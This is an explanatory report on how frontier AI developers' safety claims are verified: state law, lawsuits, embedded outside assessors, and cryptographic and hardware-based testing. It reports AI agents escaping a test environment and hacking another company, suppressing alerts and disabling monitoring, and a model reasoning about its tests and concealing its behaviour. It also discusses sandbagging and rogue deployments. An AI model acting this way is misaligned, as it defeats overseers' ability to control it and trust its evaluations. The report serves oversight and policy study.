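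In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first accusation under the law, alleging that OpenAI had broken its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had rated the model as high risk for cybersecurity. The group said this rating required safeguards against deception and sabotage that the company had not put in place. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". Commitments in a framework are hard to enforce if the developer can decide what they mean.

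In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the hack below the threshold for a compulsory report under the law, SB 53. Many people had expected the law to cover this sort of event, but it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round its controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The public learned of the hack because OpenAI announced it. In August the company, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

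California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). Both grounds are much broader than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and that its promises about safety are deceptive. A court may therefore have to decide how far a developer's general assurances can depart from its own test results.

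California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own publications. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as its later research on how hard capable models are to supervise. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major developer had identified. If a court rules against OpenAI, other companies' lawyers may well advise them to publish less.

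### Trust but verify

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, summed up its approach as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, makes the fullest case for this approach. Governments risk locking in bad rules if they regulate early and leaving people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, since they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check and lawmakers can build on later. Contributors to the study have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the reports, so the study reflects the views of people close to the system.

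The law relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying their compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that it has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues partly accept this, since they want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Illinois's audits will help from 2028, but they examine only whether a developer obeyed the law and followed its own framework. An auditor could confirm that the company ran every test it promised and still not know whether the model has a dangerous ability that those tests missed.

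The fines are also small. California's maximum is $1 million, which is about 18 hours' revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, the state's threshold for a large developer. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million late in the process (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Europe's maximum is 3% of revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. If a developer gains more from a false statement than it would lose to the fine, the fine alone won't deter it, even if it is certain to be caught. Defenders of the American laws can fairly answer that a proven lie would cost a developer far more in lost customers and private lawsuits than in fines, but someone would again have to prove the lie.

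A company may also avoid bad news by not looking for it. The duty to report an incident begins when the developer discovers it, and Anthropic had nothing to report about its filters until it checked them. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of revealing a problem that would cost $50 million in delays and repairs. Running the test would cost the company $5 million on average, while skipping it would risk a $1 million fine, even if the company's framework required the test. A company that thinks ahead would also consider the harm the problem could do if it stayed hidden, but that harm would come later and might fall mostly on other people.

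Requiring particular tests would reduce this temptation, and Europe comes closer to doing so than California. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and revise them, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's changes to its voluntary policy show how much room this leaves. Its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report states that Anthropic's models may give attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but a reader who saw only that the models were below the threshold would not learn that it had changed.

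Lawmakers could also protect companies that report their own failures. American pilots who promptly report their unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. A similar rule for AI would make it less risky for developers to look for failures and admit them. Officials would learn of more failures like the one in Anthropic's filters, but admissions would be weaker evidence of a developer's honesty because secretive companies would make them too.

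## Outside assessors with confidential access

Developers leave some evidence out of their public reports because it would help attackers or competitors. They can still show it in confidence to an independent outside assessor, which tells the public what it concluded. The public then relies on the assessor's word instead of the developer's. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the purpose of external testing as validating the company's safety claims and protecting it against blind spots.

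An assessor's report is stronger evidence when the assessor can see more and may publish more of what it finds. In an earlier example, passing a test that caught 80% of liars lowered the suspicion of lying from 50% to 17%. Suppose an assessor catches the same share of liars, but the developer can keep half of the damaging findings out of the published report. Then 60 in 100 liars still receive a clean report, and such a report lowers the suspicion only to about 38%.

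### Levels of access

| What the assessor gets | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| **Public interface** | That the product, with its safeguards on, can do a task |
| **Unfiltered model** | What the model can do when nothing blocks its answers |
| **Written reasoning** | Whether a failure was genuine and whether a success was cheating |
| **Internal documents and answers from staff** | Which models exist, how the developer tested them and who uses them |
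| **Presence on site** | Whether daily practice matches the documents, and what happened during training |

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had the first four levels of access in some form. OpenAI gave it the final model, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR's list of what it received includes nothing that would have let it train the model further, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so METR could not look for abilities that appear only after extra training.

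A model's reasoning is the text it writes for itself before it answers. Reading it helps most with "cannot" claims, because a model that fails on purpose may write down that it is doing so. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using an AI monitor to read GPT-5's reasoning. The monitor caught many cases of cheating, and its use helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming deliberately. But finding nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning does not prove that nothing is wrong. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers objected that a model might pursue a hidden aim without writing it down, especially if training had put pressure on what it wrote.

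For that review, Anthropic also gave METR its unredacted report, a critique by an internal team and interviews with key staff. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its judgement would depend on, and asked follow-up questions, such as how the company had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle. The answers were still Anthropic's own statements, and METR could not publish the responses to the checklist. But a false answer is riskier for a company in this setting, because the assessor can compare it with documents and what other employees say.

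Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators should work on site at AI companies. Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. By then, the company's own staff may have been using the model for months, and some of the worst failures could happen during that time. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. According to Apollo, no test of a final version could have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face hack, because it arose much earlier in development.

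Researchers can study a model in more depth by examining the numbers inside it as it runs. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) describe a way to let an assessor run any procedure on a model without being able to copy its weights. They preferred that assessors do this work on site but considered that unfeasible in March 2025. Developers began admitting assessors about a year and a half later.

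Even an assessor with good access depends on what the company hands over. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, investigated the Hugging Face hack using about 1,300 very long transcripts. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that their major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. Without that data, the investigators could have published a misleading account in good faith.

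### The Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026, METR went beyond single models and assessed four companies at once: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether AI agents working inside them could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, describes the procedure.

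Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and see the model's raw reasoning. Each also answered questions about the model's abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR tested the models and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report. The companies had no right to approve this report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

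METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against attempts to stop them. In a later summary for its supporters, METR (2026) added that the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. Outsiders without access could not have established this about unreleased models.

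METR acknowledged the arrangement's weaknesses. Until a company had approved the use of its information, it could leave without public disclosure. Suppose ten companies enter such a process, four of them receive a damaging private report, and two of those four leave. The public report would then cover eight companies, 25% of them with serious problems, instead of ten companies with 40%. METR does not report that any company left, but under this rule readers couldn't have learned of a departure from the public report alone.

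The companies could also redact their information, and METR noted a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

A less visible weakness was METR's need to stay on good terms with the companies. This affected its decision to offer a silent exit and made it slower to object to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a government that wanted to know which of the four was ahead would learn little from the report, although METR had tested all four companies' best models within a month.

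### Private evidence and public versions

In October 2026, three METR researchers reviewed part of the risk report that Anthropic had published in August, working only from the company's internal version (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

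Since the reassurance depends on what the models of July could not do, it says little about their successors.

Jurkovic and colleagues also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples the company had left out of the public version. A company has a good security reason to withhold details of how its monitoring failed, since they might help someone evade it, but these details are also among the least flattering it has. The public version of a risk report can therefore look better than the private one even if nobody intends to mislead.

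Redaction doesn't always have this effect. When METR reviewed Anthropic's first such report in 2025, it examined the scope of the redactions, the reasons for them, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they hid anything material to METR's disagreements. It found them reasonable on balance and persuaded Anthropic to describe some of the removed material. Readers who have only the public version can't tell whether a redaction hides something important.

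In a second case from 2026, Anthropic wrote in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's private version gave an estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. One indicator in that version implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but many readers would have imagined a figure well below two.

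METR learned this during a more thorough assessment, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. It saw test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and it interviewed researchers, but it neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

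The public could check very little of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

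Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who had worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, had argued against this kind of outcome in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra accepts that the public must trust assessors not to lie outright, but doesn't think it should have to trust their scientific judgement. If assessors publish only verdicts, nobody can tell which assessors are rigorous, and a company can hire a friendly one. Cotra also thinks companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, so assessors should concentrate on producing new evidence. Anthropic objects that evidence good enough to convince outsiders may also be worth stealing, a familiar concern in arms control.

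METR's record partly shows whether it is independent. In four reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk in question was low. A captured assessor would have said the same, so these agreements are little evidence of independence. METR's criticisms are more informative. For example, its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

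One of the agreements also depended partly on public evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Assessors would not have this evidence for a model used only inside the company.

### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to give outside assessors access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a six-member METR team had begun to receive this access. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and narrower publication rights.

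OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a non-profit, will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine human control.

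None of the four is mainly meant to measure how capable OpenAI's models are, but they could strengthen capability claims indirectly, for example by finding out whether models hide their abilities during tests.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will work on site for six weeks from early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI employees. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about such internal models. Rivals and regulators would most like to know about these models, because outsiders cannot otherwise test them. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

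Apollo may publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can say so. The rule protects the company from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also lets OpenAI block an accurate account that Apollo can't prove another way. A formal confirmation has an advantage over a casual remark because the company would be answerable for it if it turned out to be false.

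| Assessment | What the developer could do to the published version |
|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approve or reject the text |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redact its own information or leave silently, but not block the report |
| METR's misalignment review, October 2026 | Veto or redact (Anthropic did neither) |
| METR's study of research speed, November 2026 | Redact non-public information, with METR free to disclose that it had |
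| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Request redactions and bar results on internal models |

Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, and Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage the employees with the most to tell. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects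 to deepen the relationships over time.

Some of the caution is justified, because every assessor who holds a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near misses. Having assessors work on a company's premises and devices reduces this risk but makes them more dependent on the company.

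### Government testers

AISI and its American counterpart CAISI have had confidential access for longer than most private assessors. In August 2024, the American institute that later became CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their major models before and after release. Such agreements are voluntary. A government tester can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a non-profit lacks, and it doesn't depend on donors.

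AISI tests how models behave as well as whether they have dangerous skills. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated work as research assistants at an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use. A model that can tell the difference might behave well only during tests, which would make good results less reassuring.

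Callahan (2026), in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*, reports that AISI, METR and Apollo all found evidence of GPT-5.6 reasoning about its tests and concealing its behaviour, and that the US government still cleared the model. Officials may have had good reasons, since a model can behave oddly in tests without being dangerous enough to block. But a foreign government would need to know why they cleared it, and the clearance doesn't explain that.

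Foreign governments may also doubt the testers, because AISI answers to the British government and CAISI to the American one. Allies and domestic regulators are likely to trust their findings most.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside large banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

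Outside AI assessors are closer to bank regulators in financial independence than they appear. American national banks pay the fees that fund their federal regulator, but the law obliges them to pay, so they can't punish a harsh examiner by withholding them. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace, and METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Neither seems to need a developer's money, but both need its permission for access, which a developer can withdraw more easily than a bank can stop paying its regulator.

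Conflicts of interest from personal ties are harder to dismiss. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that many METR employees would have to step aside under the rules that apply to accountants. Few people outside this circle understand frontier models well enough to assess them, so stricter rules would leave even fewer assessors. Goodfire has a more ordinary conflict, since Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for over $5 billion. Goodfire's findings are also mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

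The bigger difference is that a bank can't pick its examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. That is reasonable, but a developer that chooses its assessors can also avoid the ones it fears. All of OpenAI's choices so far have been respected groups, as Mowshowitz acknowledges.

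Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for further access, whereas a bank that refuses to show regulators its records can lose its licence. Transluce has partly addressed this by reserving the right to publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. If it does, readers can draw their own conclusions from a refusal, which they could not do in METR's pilot because a company could leave without the public being told.

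The European Union comes closer to the banking model. Under its AI Act, the AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to test it and seek fines against a developer that refuses.

Bank examiners also keep most of their findings secret, and the public tolerates this because examiners can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, and its influence comes from what it publishes, so a redaction weakens it more than secrecy weakens an examiner. Legal powers don't guarantee that problems get fixed, though. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it when it collapsed in March 2023.

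## Testing a model without exposing it

An assessor that works inside a company learns secrets it could leak, so the company picks one it trusts. Rival governments can rarely agree on an assessor to trust. Engineers have therefore designed tests that keep the model's weights hidden from the assessor and the assessor's questions hidden from the developer.

### Two sets of secrets

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this difficulty the mutual privacy problem. A developer may want to hide its model's weights, architecture, training methods and safeguards, and sometimes even which version it is running. An assessor may want to hide its questions and how it marks the answers. Let *P* be what a party wants to keep private and *R* what it requires from the other party. The problem arises when both of these overlaps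 contain something:

*P*(developer) ∩ *R*(assessor) and *P*(assessor) ∩ *R*(developer).

When an assessor tests a model through the developer's ordinary interface, the questions reach the developer's servers in plain text. The developer can promise not to store them, but questions also leak into training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong signs of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it tested. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this risk is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI puzzles instead of the fully secret one.

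A developer that has seen the test questions can train its model to answer them, which makes the model look more capable than it is. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer could also train its model to do badly on them, which would support a false claim that the model lacks a capability. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be too dangerous to share with anyone.

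The assessor could avoid these problems by running the model on its own computers, but then it would hold the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside assessor that has received a frontier model's weights so it could keep its questions secret.

### Testing inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer that runs agreed code and hides the data inside, even from the computer's owner. The chip encrypts everything the enclave writes to memory with a temporary key, which it creates at start-up and destroys at shut-down. The manufacturer also gives each chip a permanent secret key, which the chip uses to sign an attestation, a report of the software it has loaded. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone verify that the signature came from the chip.

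Trask and colleagues explain the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, names the richer person and deletes everything. One of them starts it in an enclave, both check the attestation, and both send in their balances. A model test works in much the same way. The steps below combine Trask and colleagues' procedure with a commitment to the weights and the public registry of results that *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes:

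1. The developer publishes a hash commitment to the weights, which fixes the model before the test begins.
2. Both sides approve the programs that will run the model, ask the questions and mark the answers.
3. One side rents the machine and starts the enclave. The chip hashes each layer of software before running it, then signs the list of hashes. The report also includes a random number that the other side has just sent, so nobody can reuse an old report.
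4. Each side builds the same software from its public source code and compares the hashes. If they match, the developer sends in the weights and the assessor sends in the questions, both encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
5. The enclave hashes the weights, checks them against the commitment and runs the test.
6. Only the result that both sides agreed on leaves the enclave, which then shuts down.
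7. The result goes into a public registry beside the commitment, so that customers and regulators can compare the tested model with the one in use.

In step 2, either side may also want to hide some of its code. Trask and colleagues let that side black out passages if software confirms that the hidden code calls only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The developer can then hide how its model is built, and the assessor can still be fairly sure that the hidden code isn't copying the questions.

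Trask and colleagues argue that somebody could break these guarantees only if the machine's owner colluded with the chip maker. That is reassuring to two American companies renting a machine from a third, but much less reassuring if one party owns the machine or has power over the chip maker.

### Pilots so far

In 2024 Anthropic and the UK AISI tried the method with software from the non-profit OpenMined. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the test ran in under two hours. But the trial had no real secrets to protect, because it used GPT-2, an old public model, and part of a public set of biology questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Trask and colleagues say the trial used five of those questions.

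On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test in which both sides had real secrets to protect, in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, small enough to run on a single graphics chip (GPU). AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tested it with questions from MLCommons, an industry body, that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. Both tests examined whether the model would produce harmful content, so neither tried to find the limit of a dangerous ability. Trask and colleagues describe the method in detail but publish no scores.

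They estimate the extra computing at less than 5%, based on a figure from NVIDIA, the GPU's maker, rather than their own measurements. The legal agreements and code reviews took more effort than the computing.

The pilot left three gaps. Google couldn't rewrite all of its code in public software, and nobody outside Google could inspect the rest. Outsiders couldn't fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash, because each build includes a private signing key. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, so Google was the developer, the owner of the machine and part of the checking process. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, but a hostile government probably wouldn't.

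*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal, would let assessors examine a model's internal computations as well as its answers. These computations may reveal abilities that the model suppresses in its answers, or hazardous knowledge that the developer tried and failed to remove. Assessors would take their measurements through a standard interface that hides the weights, and a controlled exit would limit how much information could leave. The proposal offers three ways to divide control of the system, so that a developer can choose one it accepts. It describes the enclaves as ready for production, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

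Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tried a similar design on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, run across eight GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that the protection made these inspections 33–38% slower and ordinary use about 5–7% slower. They write for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves.

The inspection tool causes most of that difference. A computer's main processor normally sends the GPU one instruction per token, to replay a recorded sequence of operations. The tool can't copy anything out during a replay, so the processor has to send hundreds of separate instructions instead, each over an encrypted link. In one set of timings, a task took 0.445 seconds with neither the tool nor the protection, 1.567 seconds with the tool alone, and 2.168 seconds with both, nearly five times as long as with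 neither. Better software could recover much of the lost time.

Current enclaves are typically impractical for frontier models whose weights fill several terabytes, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes a gap between the secure testing systems that are possible and those already in place.

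### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on trusted chips at all. The developer runs the test on its own computers and publishes a proof of this statement:

there are weights *w* and a random number *r* such that H(*w*, *r*) = *c*, and the model with weights *w* scores *s* on test *T*.

The commitment *c*, the test *T* and the score *s* are public, but only the developer knows *w* and *r*. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) demonstrated such proofs on a range of real models in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*.

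To make the proof, the developer's software records every intermediate number in the run. A correct record satisfies one equation for each addition, multiplication and rounding step. The software combines these equations into a polynomial that is zero everywhere if they all hold. If any equation fails, the polynomial is not zero everywhere, and a polynomial of degree *d* in one variable can then equal zero at no more than *d* points. Checking one random point out of *N* therefore misses the error with a probability of at most *d*/*N*. With a degree of a million and 2^124 possible points, that is less than 1 in 10^31. Real systems use many such checks, and add random numbers to the values they disclose so that these reveal nothing about the weights.

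This method hides the weights from the assessor, but the developer still sees the questions because it has to run them. South and colleagues' proofs cover public questions. An assessor can keep its questions secret until the developer has committed to the weights, which stops the developer from training that model on them. The developer can still train its next model on them, so the assessor needs new questions each time. The assessor also can't use questions that are too dangerous to share with the developer.

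Proofs have become much faster, but they still take far longer than running the model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system for models with around 30 billion parameters and compares it with FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking only a random sample of the computation. The table also includes zkLLM, an older system that both papers discuss.

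| System | Largest model with a reported full proof | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **zkLLM (2024)** | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one run | Yes |
| **Sable** | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| **FlashProve** | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses about 16 billion | About 111 tokens per second, in batches | Yes |
| **FlashProve-Next** | 0.6 billion, by sampling | 450 seconds for one reply | Yes |

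The times in the table are all for a single GPU, but the GPUs and tasks differ, so the systems can't be ranked from them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. By default, FlashProve also checks only one output token per 1,024 tokens, whereas Sable checks the whole reply.

Sable's proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving a model's answers to a 1,000-question quiz would cost $64 and take about 26 hours on one GPU. One attempt at AISI's simulated corporate network, which has a budget of 100 million tokens, would need about 24,400 such proofs, costing roughly $1,560 and taking 26 days. By Solberg's estimate, about 20,000 proofs of this kind would leak a secret model's weights, so a single attempt could leak them. The proofs would cover only the model's replies,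 so the assessor would also have to run the simulated network.

These proofs also concern a slightly different model from the one in use. AI models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and their results can change with the hardware and the order of additions. A proof needs exact whole numbers, so Sable converts the model first. For the model with 32 billion parameters, the converted version and the original rank the same next token first at 86.3% of positions. Converted versions of two similar models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on general knowledge and mathematics tests. That is close enough for most purposes, but a claim that the converted model cannot do something doesn't strictly cover the original.

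Song avoids the conversion by allowing for rounding errors in each step and checking a random sample of steps. If at least half of the computation is wrong, the chance that *k* random samples all miss it is at most (1/2)^*k*. With 105 samples, even a developer that tried 2^64 times would have less than one chance in 2^40 of passing undetected. But the default threshold is half, so a developer could fake just under half of the computation on every reply and stay within the rules. Song estimates that lowering the threshold to 10% would take over six times as many samples.

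*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster kind of sampling. Committing to a whole run of a model with 7 billion parameters takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove one. However, each check reveals some of the model's weights, so developers that want to hide their weights can't use it.

### Proving which model is in use

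A developer could show that the model in use is the one that was tested by always running it in enclaves. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that Apple, WhatsApp and others already design AI services this way to convince users that nobody reads their messages. The user's software checks the attestation before it sends anything. An auditor could request the same attestation from every machine the company declares, without seeing any conversations. The companies have a commercial reason to make this work, which they don't have for most ideas for verifying AI.

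A developer could also attach a proof to each reply. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) gives this as the purpose of FlashProve, and suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. They would also reduce some doubts about claims that a model can do something. Suppose a developer committed to its model's weights before a rival chose a cipher for the model to break, then proved that those weights produced the solution from a published prompt. The rival would have much less reason to suspect that human cryptographers had done the work.

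Fingerprints require far fewer resources. *TOPLOC* stores a 258-byte fingerprint for every 32 tokens, computed from the model's internal values as it runs. A checker reruns the text through the model and compares fingerprints. In *TOPLOC*'s tests, this caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. But the checker needs the weights, so an outsider would have to do this inside an enclave. Comparing only the text of the replies is weaker still. Song cites research showing that such tests fail when the developer swaps models for 20% of requests or fewer.

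A matching hash confirms only the components that were hashed. Developers can greatly raise a model's score by changing its settings or tools, as the puzzle games showed, without changing the hash of its weights. Gloria Z considers incomplete measurement perhaps the most likely way for an enclave to fail, and cites an audit of WhatsApp's design that stressed this problem. Any further training, however, does change the hash, so a developer that updates its model every few weeks would have to repeat the tests or persuade regulators that the update made no difference.

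### When neither side trusts the other's chips

A government that wants to monitor a rival's data centre can't rely on enclaves if the rival might have tampered with the chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sketches a design for this case. Its author, Cankaya, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and presents the design as a working draft for others to criticise.

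Small devices called network taps copy the data passing along the cables between the servers. They hash it and send the inspecting government only the signed hashes, while the owner keeps the data. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the owner must enter the matching records into a sealed group of computers with no outside connection. These computers rerun the work with the declared model and check that they get the recorded output. They release only an answer in a form both governments agreed on, such as whether the model was on an approved list.

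The owner can't know in advance which records the inspectors will choose, so it can't prepare honest records only for those. If one job in 10,000 breaks the rules and the inspectors check 10,000 random jobs a day, they have a 63% chance of finding a violation on the first day and a 99.9% chance within a week.

Each government trusts only chips made in its own country, so no digital part of this system depends on chips that both trust. Instead, several simple devices from different suppliers compute the same hashes and compare them. The owner also receives a copy of everything that leaves a tap, so it can check that none of the owner's secrets are hidden in the output. In the sealed room, computers of different makes repeat the same calculation. Rounding differences between chips make the results harder to compare, but a checker that knows the exact hardware and software can predict many of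 these differences.

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, as much as the hardware it monitors, and to take weeks or months to install. Nobody has built the full system. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues examine several designs based on chips, taps and power sensors, and expect that states will be able to evade them until researchers make substantial progress.

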